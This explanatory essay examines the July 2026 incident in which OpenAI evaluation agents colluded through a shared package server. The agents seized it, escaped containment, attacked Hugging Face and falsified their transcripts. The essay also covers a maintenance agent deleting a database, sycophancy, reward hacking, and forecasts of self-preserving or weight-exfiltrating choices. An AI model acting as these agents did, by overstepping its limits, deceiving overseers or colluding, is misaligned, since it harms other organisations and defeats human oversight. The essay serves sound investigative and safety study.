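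### Two faults that OpenAI traced

GPT-4o's excessive flattery was a simpler case because it followed a single update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling back to the previous version three days later. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the restored version gave more balanced answers. The rollback was therefore a counterfactual test of the whole update, and it left little doubt that something in the update had caused the flattery.

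It is much less clear which part of the update was responsible. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

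OpenAI suspected that the fault appeared only when the changes were combined. Testing each change separately will not find a fault of that kind. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight training runs, each with its own evaluation, and ten changes would require 1,024. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no ready measurements from before the release for comparison.

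A later fault was easier to trace to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Investigators then took answers to the same training problems and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words.

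This worked because mentions of goblins are easy to count and the investigators could see how each reward had scored alternative answers. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence is partly circumstantial, but it is considerably stronger than a rise in mentions alone would be.

As mentions increased under the Nerdy personality, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI found many of the words in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5, and it believes that reusing the models' own answers reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. By then, removing the original reward was not enough, and OpenAI also had to filter the data. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but a willingness to break rules has no such marker, and Askin and Ustaomeroglu's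 results suggest that this willingness could pass to another model through data that looks harmless.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Auditors with access to a model's weights can train altered copies of the model as well as query it. If they have a series of checkpoints, they can also establish roughly when a disposition grew. This is often the most precise result that current methods support with much confidence. To connect the disposition to a kind of task or reward, auditors also need the training data and the scores. They usually can't trace it to individual examples, and in reinforcement learning there may be no small set of examples responsible for it. A decision, such as adding the thumbs-up signal, can be easier to identify than the examples it affected, provided the developer kept a record of it.

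METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asks that independent researchers be able to run the models involved and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar conduct. For the most thorough work, it suggests removing parts of the data and retraining. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's own inquiry with Redwood Research (2026) did not cover the earlier incidents from training, so almost everything known about the origins of the July behaviour comes from OpenAI. OpenAI has preserved the internal research model's weights. If it also kept the earlier checkpoints, tasks and scores, someone could still run the retraining experiment.

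## Human and organisational causes, and who investigates them

Retraining might explain why the July agents were inclined to leave their tasks, but not why OpenAI was still running them. Eleven days before agents reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to agents in the same evaluation. To explain why OpenAI kept running the agents, investigators have to look at the people and the organisation around the model, and specialists in older technologies disagree about how to do this.

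### Three accounts of accidents

In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as a series of layers, each with gaps. In this "Swiss cheese model", harm gets through only when the gaps in every layer line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors at the scene, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier. The maintenance agent's deletion of the bookkeeping firm's database was the active failure. The latent conditions were the unnecessary permission to delete, the missing confirmation step and the lapsed backups. Reason would look for the cause mainly in these conditions, because the next error will pass through the same gaps.

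In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow would therefore name the design of the whole system as the cause, rather than the small faults that happened to combine. He warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity, and he thought people should give up some technologies.

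Perrow offered no good way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to call an accident "normal" afterwards. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain even Perrow's main example. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant in 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer had not passed on its own engineers' warnings to other operators.

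The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators up to managers and regulators, each of which must keep some process within safe limits. A controller needs the authority to act, information about what is happening and an accurate understanding of the process. If that understanding is wrong, an accident can happen even though every component works as designed. For the deleted database, Leveson would ask what the hosting company's managers believed the agent could do, how they would have discovered their mistake, and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them. Her method reveals causes that a search for broken parts would miss. But every accident involves some inadequate control, and STAMP does not show which inadequacy mattered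 most.

### Factors centred on the agent

Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which builds on Reason's work. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the wider organisation. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from such methods, but build their own three categories around an AI agent.

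System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever people use it. They include training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, tools and information. A customer-service agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, arise from system and contextual factors.

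In the July breach, the training that rewarded forbidden routes was a system factor, and the impossible tasks and shared package server were contextual factors. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. Sorting causes this way helps find remedies, because different people control each kind. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking data, the developer can improve how the agent screens its inputs, and the firm using it can block untrusted sites.

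These agent-centred categories have no obvious place for a supervisor who learns that agents are misbehaving and lets them continue. In the aviation system, that decision would fall under supervision. An investigator who used only the agent-centred categories could fill in all of them for the July breach and still leave out the decisions OpenAI's staff made in June and July.

### From the first notes to the restart

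Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another on OpenAI's package server since 12 May. On 26 May, some of them used the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from those notes. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board at about this time, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report what the team did in response.

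On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged systematic probing of machines on the research network. Responders traced the probing to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

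The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account and plug-ins that no employee had authorised, and realised that the agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July the company had built a replacement, removed a login that many runs had shared and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. It also reported the flaw to the software's developer.

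OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Three hours later, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw.

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June and again on 5 July, so the failure was in how people responded to the alerts. The staff on call aren't solely responsible for that failure. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and who can decide to pause an evaluation, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June. An unclear rule of this kind is what Reason calls a latent condition, and other staff working under it would probably have given the same advice.

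Perrow's account explains why the server became a problem. OpenAI had provided it partly to keep agents away from public websites, but the agents used it both to get out and to meet one another. The weeks before the breach were not tightly coupled, however, because staff had ten days between the first alert and the restart and could pause the evaluations, as they did after 5 July. Even if some failure of containment was inevitable, staff had plenty of time to intervene in this one.

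Leveson's account best fits the decision to restart. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet when the company repaired the server eight days later, the board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to OpenAI. They seem to have thought the problem was a vulnerable server, and they fixed the vulnerability they knew about. But a group of agents also kept searching for ways out and telling one another what they found. The replacement server still let any agent that could install packages leave messages, and the evaluation still included impossible tasks.

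Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did stop its evaluations in early July, and the breach followed the restart. A halt would have helped if staff had used it to find out why agents were communicating and to remove their means of doing so. The decision to restart without taking these steps probably mattered more than letting the earlier run continue. But that decision would have been easier to avoid if the responders' findings had reached senior staff in June.

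### Which warnings were clear at the time

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were, which is known as hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked them to rate the likelihood of several outcomes. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. An investigator can reduce this bias by separating what staff knew on each date from what they or others learned later.

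| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | No sign that anyone had noticed the notes | Training had reinforced such communication |
| 26 May | A team had seen message-board use and forbidden internet access at about this time | Agents had also used strangers' exposed credentials on Hugging Face |
| 27 June | Agents were using a message board and probing the internal network | They had held administrator rights since the day before |
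| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package server | Another flaw would let them out within days |

The notes of 12 and 13 May are warnings only in hindsight. OpenAI recovered much of this history by searching millions of old runs after the breach, once it knew what to look for. The observations around 26 May are harder to judge because they showed that containment had failed, which was reason enough to repair it, but gave little indication that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

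The responders on 27 June had a largely correct diagnosis. The on-call staff have some defence, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and an alert about probing might look like a side effect of the test. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so readers cannot tell how unusual this one looked. The message board is harder to excuse, because each agent was supposed to work isolated from the others, and a shared board breached that condition however common network alerts were.

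Staff may also have grown used to such breaches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle was lost, NASA's engineers had come to accept damage to its booster rockets' seals because earlier flights had survived it. A letter to OpenAI from the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". That is consistent with Vaughan's explanation, but one employee's remark cannot show what the on-call staff were thinking.

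By 5 July there was little room for doubt about what the agents might do. They had already broken into the server once, and the new run would give similar agents similar reasons to try again. Nobody could have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular, and OpenAI could not have known about the next flaw. But it could have restarted on a smaller scale, left out the tasks that no model had solved, and watched the replacement server for messages.

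OpenAI may also have been warned that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind, according to media reports mentioned in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). How much weight the warning deserves depends on who received it, when, and how closely it described what happened. The last point matters because critics of any large project can usually find a general prediction of trouble after something goes wrong.

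OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The hindsight qualification is fair for the notes in May but too generous for 27 June, when the responders already had enough information to see that the agents had broken the conditions of the test.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When its new monitoring of agents' reasoning raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A comparable rule in June would have stopped the run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company developed the current system knowing what the July agents had done, so the comparison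 is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on an unfamiliar failure.

OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Its technical report does not identify the guidance the on-call staff were following or the people who approved the restart. Those facts would matter to a court considering negligence and would show whether the new rules address the actual reasons for the decisions.

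### When complete records do not settle the cause

Even if OpenAI published every message about the restart, investigators might not agree on the main cause of the breach. Financial regulators had the same problem after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes.

The exchanges had electronic records of the orders and trades. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent nearly five months on a joint report. They gave a central role to one investment firm's automated programme, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The programme aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-speed traders began rapidly passing contracts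 among themselves, volume rose and the programme sold faster. CME, the exchange where these contracts traded, objected that the firm's order made up only 1.3% of their trading volume that day.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They said his large orders had contributed to the crash, though the joint report had not identified his trading as a factor. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not settle how much he had affected the market. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed detailed market data in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and found it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. They thought the regulators' original explanation fitted the data better.

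The records showed who had placed each order, but not what thousands of other traders would have done without the large sale or without Sarao, and nobody could rerun that afternoon to find out. Several causes may also have been necessary together. The large sale might have done little harm on a calmer day, but investors were already nervous about Greece's debts.

Regulators found a useful safeguard despite the dispute. Prices began to recover after an automatic mechanism paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. In June 2010, more than three months before the joint report, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved similar pauses for individual shares.

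Investigators of the July breach have one advantage, because they could use a simulation to test the effect of the impossible tasks or the message board. But they can't rerun the decision to restart, so there they depend on documents and on what people are willing to tell them. It therefore matters a great deal who questions those people.

### What a developer can find out about itself

OpenAI's own investigation produced evidence that outsiders could not have obtained, including facts that embarrassed the company. The public knows about the advice of 27 June because OpenAI disclosed it.

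But the company also chose which questions to pursue and which answers to publish. It hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check important findings and to assist its lawyers. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the planned remedies. These checks can catch technical errors, but they protect less well against a decision to leave something out, because everyone involved was part of OpenAI or working for it.

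### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The agreement set seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. It also excluded two questions relevant to future danger: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether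 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The period included 27 June and 5 July, but because of these exclusions, Wijk and colleagues could examine little of what OpenAI's staff decided on those days. They saw only one transcript from before the package server was replaced. For the days between 26 June and 6 July, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. They therefore cannot confirm or correct OpenAI's account of why the evaluation continued and then resumed.

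OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its emphasis and tone, among other things. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted the free computing credits.

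In a letter dated 9 September, Blumenthal accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a related criticism in The Guardian, saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

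The need for a developer's consent can influence an investigation even if the investigators are honest and unpaid. A developer that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next inquiry, and other developers may then refuse too. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

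They nevertheless stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked, and they see the exercise as a strong precedent. The report supports them to some extent, since it describes how little of the activity OpenAI's first set of transcripts covered and how agents falsified records, neither of which flatters the company. This is good evidence that they did not suppress their main findings, but it does not answer the objection that OpenAI's most consequential decisions were outside their remit.

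### METR's own standard for an inquiry

The proposal METR published the day before the agreement contains two groups of questions, according to The Decoder. The first is about the misbehaviour itself, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other conditions. The second is about the misbehaviour's origins in training and whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. METR wanted investigators to be able to interview staff, as well as have access to the models and training data.

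The July inquiry therefore met only part of METR's own standard, answering much of the first group of questions and none of the second. METR had allowed for this by suggesting that narrower investigations could establish basic facts while a full one continued. That order is sensible if the full investigation follows.

In the Decoder's account, even the full version concentrates on the model. Its questions about safeguards and remedies come close to covering management, but none deals with who knew about earlier misbehaviour or who authorised the evaluation to continue. Investigators could add these questions when they interview staff. An inquiry that left them out could explain the agents' conduct well without establishing why OpenAI gave them a second opportunity.

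METR has continued to work with developers. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. In October 2026, they reported several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. Such work can help prevent future incidents by finding weaknesses before they cause harm, but it does not reconstruct decisions that people have already made.

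### An investigator with legal powers

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates air accidents in the United States, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. It can compel companies to produce evidence and can hire outside experts. According to Common Dreams, the proposed AI investigator would act only after a clearly defined trigger and would investigate only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face overlapping investigations.

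Such a body could require OpenAI to produce the messages about the 7 July restart, question the people who approved it, and decide for itself whether training was relevant. These powers would remove the main weakness of inviting outsiders, which is the need for the developer's consent.

An investigator of AI failures would depend on the developer's knowledge. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers take part in its fact-finding because they understand their aircraft best, and an investigator of AI failures would need similar help to interpret a company's training system. It would also need enough computing power to rerun the models. Without this help and computing power, it might learn little from the weights even with full legal access to them.

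The NTSB investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This encourages people to speak openly about mistakes. But victims' families, or a company in Hugging Face's position, need a separate process to get compensation, and that process may have to establish many of the same facts again.

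midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee on disaster management and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Blumenthal, who had set a deadline of 24 September, asked for a list of all incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activity. That list would bear on whether there is a wider pattern, a question METR and Redwood had to leave aside. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the breach, similar risks across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

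Senators can demand answers about management that an invited researcher cannot, but they rarely have the expertise to test a technical reply. A permanent investigator could have both the power and the expertise, but its investigations would probably be slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its final report, and an AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then. An AI investigator would therefore need to publish early findings, as the NTSB does within weeks of a major crash, and correct them as the evidence improved.

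## Whether such failures can be foreseen

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen enough to expect more trouble from the same agents. How much anyone could have foreseen before the first alert depends partly on what they were trying to predict.

Before the hosting company's maintenance agent deleted the database, someone might have predicted that it would eventually do harm that nobody had asked for. A bolder forecaster might have predicted the kind of harm, such as deleting live data to clear a storage warning, or its rate, such as one deletion in every 5,000 jobs. Predicting the exact course of events would have meant describing the mistaken note at step 19 and the deletion at step 52.

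These predictions have different uses. A company that expects some failure has reason enough to keep backups. If it knows what kind of failure to expect, it can decide which permission to withhold from the agent, and knowing the rate helps it decide whether the agent is worth using. Hardly anyone needs to know the exact course of a failure in advance. People who disagree about whether AI failures are predictable often have different predictions in mind.

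### Foreseeing the outcome but not the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict the outcome of building superhuman AI with anything like current methods, but not the steps leading to it.

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, points out that anyone who could would be able to play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. The programmers still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which people become less sure of a system's exact actions as its intelligence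 grows, but surer of the final result. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who doubted that he could write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal, but nobody writes a language model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the outcome worse but no harder to predict. They argue that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, and that those goals will only loosely match what its developers intended. They don't claim to know what the goals will be, but they think this hardly matters, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might interfere. They conclude that a system far more capable than people would take control and that people would not survive.

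They also do not expect earlier failures to help much. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

The chess comparison is most convincing when one side is much stronger. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the second by only 3½–2½, and nobody could have predicted the winner of either match just from knowing its goal. Outcomes are similarly hard to predict when agents are roughly a match for the people containing them, so the comparison is of little use for predicting what would happen in a particular week in July 2026. It also assumes that a capable system has a stable goal. A chess program has one by design, but this has to be shown for a language model.

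### What nobody can predict

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a general argument from the same idea in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than they are. They could then make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the starting assumption. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a more intelligent system will do, even if they know its goal.

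This rules out predicting every action, but much is still predictable. Some actions are obvious even to a weaker player, such as recapturing after losing a queen. People may also be able to predict the outcome, as they could when a strong chess program played an amateur, or how often something happens. A hosting company can know that one job in 5,000 ends in a deletion without knowing which one will. People can also predict that an agent without permission to delete will not delete anything unless it finds a way around the restriction.

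The argument also concerns people predicting without a machine's help. A developer can run a copy of the system in a simulation and watch what it does without needing to understand its reasoning, though this has the same difficulties as any other rerun.

Yampolskiy's conclusion matters most to developers who want to prove that a system is safe. If the system is more intelligent than they are, they cannot prove this by predicting all of its behavior, so they need limits that hold whatever it does.

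### Small failures as warnings

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepts that developers may get only one chance with a system that could do irreversible harm, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. If capabilities grow fairly continuously, he argues, systems able to do moderate harm will come first, and researchers can use them to study tendencies that would be catastrophic in later systems. He still thinks there may never be a clear alarm that convinces everybody.

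Many empirical researchers work on roughly this expectation, and some have tried to turn small signs into numerical forecasts. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries, but the released model may receive billions a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the test alone. Their method relies on a model's answers to the same query varying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, one test will almost certainly show a refusal, but repeated sampling can reveal the small chance that it complies. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, written here as p.

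Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores thin out in a regular way. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

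log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The constant a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Converting Q(n) back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries produces the harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and that a is about −3.3. The forecast is then once in 100 attempts for the riskiest of 1,000 queries and once in 10 attempts for the riskiest of 10,000. A model that looked safe in a small test would therefore give some users the harmful answer quite readily.

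To test the extreme-value method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

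In another of their experiments, which is closer to loss of control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power, keep it running or move its own weights elsewhere. The researchers used 100,000 different system prompts. Where no prompt in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is a modest gain in the cases where a developer would most want a forecast. The method had a much larger advantage in estimating how many prompts would lead the model to make the harmful choice. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

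These results are good evidence that rare behaviour can leave measurable traces before anyone sees it. But the forecasts assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of queries, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when those change. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. The method also measures only behaviour that its users have specified in advance.

### Whether failures follow a pattern

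A forecast of how a system will fail is most useful if the system tends to fail in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether more capable models will fail this consistently. Their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent agents are a "hot mess", meaning that no single goal describes their behaviour well.

They divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its results around that average. In the simplest version,

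error = bias² + variance, and error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the correct storage limit is 100 gigabytes. One agent always sets it to 90. Another sets it to 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so its average is correct. Both agents have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

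Hägele and colleagues had several models attempt each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and software repairs that automated tests could check. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This remained true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

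The results for model size were mixed. Larger versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

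Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, this would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption of a stable goal, and failures would be harder to foresee. Averaging several attempts makes the results less erratic, but an agent acting in the world often can't do this because some actions, such as deletions, can't be undone and tried again.

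RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objected that a ratio does not measure the size of the errors, so a model could score as highly incoherent and still pursue goals contrary to its owners' interests. One of the paper's researchers replied that such a model's bad goals would at least be unlikely to stay the same across runs. Another accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. A commenter added that good players of some games vary their moves on purpose, which the measure would count as noise.

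*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more technical problem. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125. The measure can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate. When the paper applied four other measures of inconsistency to three families of models, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest, even on the hardest questions.

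That undermines most of the case that larger models fail less coherently. It does not easily explain the finding about length, because models tend to be less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and lower accuracy should push the measure down. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the extra scatter may come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation between reasoning length and incoherence seems sound, but its cause is unsettled. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three mechanisms, each with its own remedy, contribute to the measure.

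Graham and colleagues also tested models on 175 questions that were so clear and serious that a consistent agent would not contradict itself when answering them. When asked each question 20 times, the widely used models took just over one position per question on average. Models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave through narrow training were much less consistent. One gave five incompatible answers to "Who are you?" Researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous ones, but this result suggests that they are a poor guide to how a consistently misaligned system would behave.

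*The Hot Mess of AI* includes a qualification that is especially relevant to what happened in July. Hägele and colleagues believed that the scoring in their tasks matched what the designers wanted. Where scoring doesn't match, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because the models get better at reaching the wrong target. If they are right, reward hacking will become more systematic.

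### The warning in May and the surprise in July

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

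Part of the evidence was METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its transcript.

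The collection shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often they occur. METR took the 18 cases it found most interesting from its own evaluations, although it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes about its models, while only three came from OpenAI. This difference may reflect how much each company discloses more than how its models behave. Companies had privately shared the remaining two cases. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

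The failures in July closely matched the kind METR had described. METR had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. It knew of no agents taking extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a scorer worked, and many had tasks that no model had ever solved.

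Almost nobody outside OpenAI seems to have foreseen the scale. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, later described five things she had got wrong when the investigation began. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several helpers, and did not expect 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated. She had wondered whether reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves during long runs. She had thought the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. She was also surprised that agents would risk their own success to help the group, and that they tried to falsify their transcripts.

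Cotra was guessing about something that had already happened, so her errors were not strictly failed forecasts. In one way they are more telling, because she knew that a breach had occurred and still underestimated it. Her surprise at the agents' apparent altruism is weaker evidence, since many of those that sacrificed their runs had little left to gain. The falsified records differ most clearly from what the May report found. None of its 44 incidents involved successful interference with evidence in the logs, whereas about 7% of the July transcripts showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another.

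The July breach partly supports Christiano's view. Most of its elements had appeared earlier on a smaller scale, in METR's collection or in OpenAI's runs. Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, a week before METR published its report. Some of the most useful warnings were inside OpenAI, which missed them.

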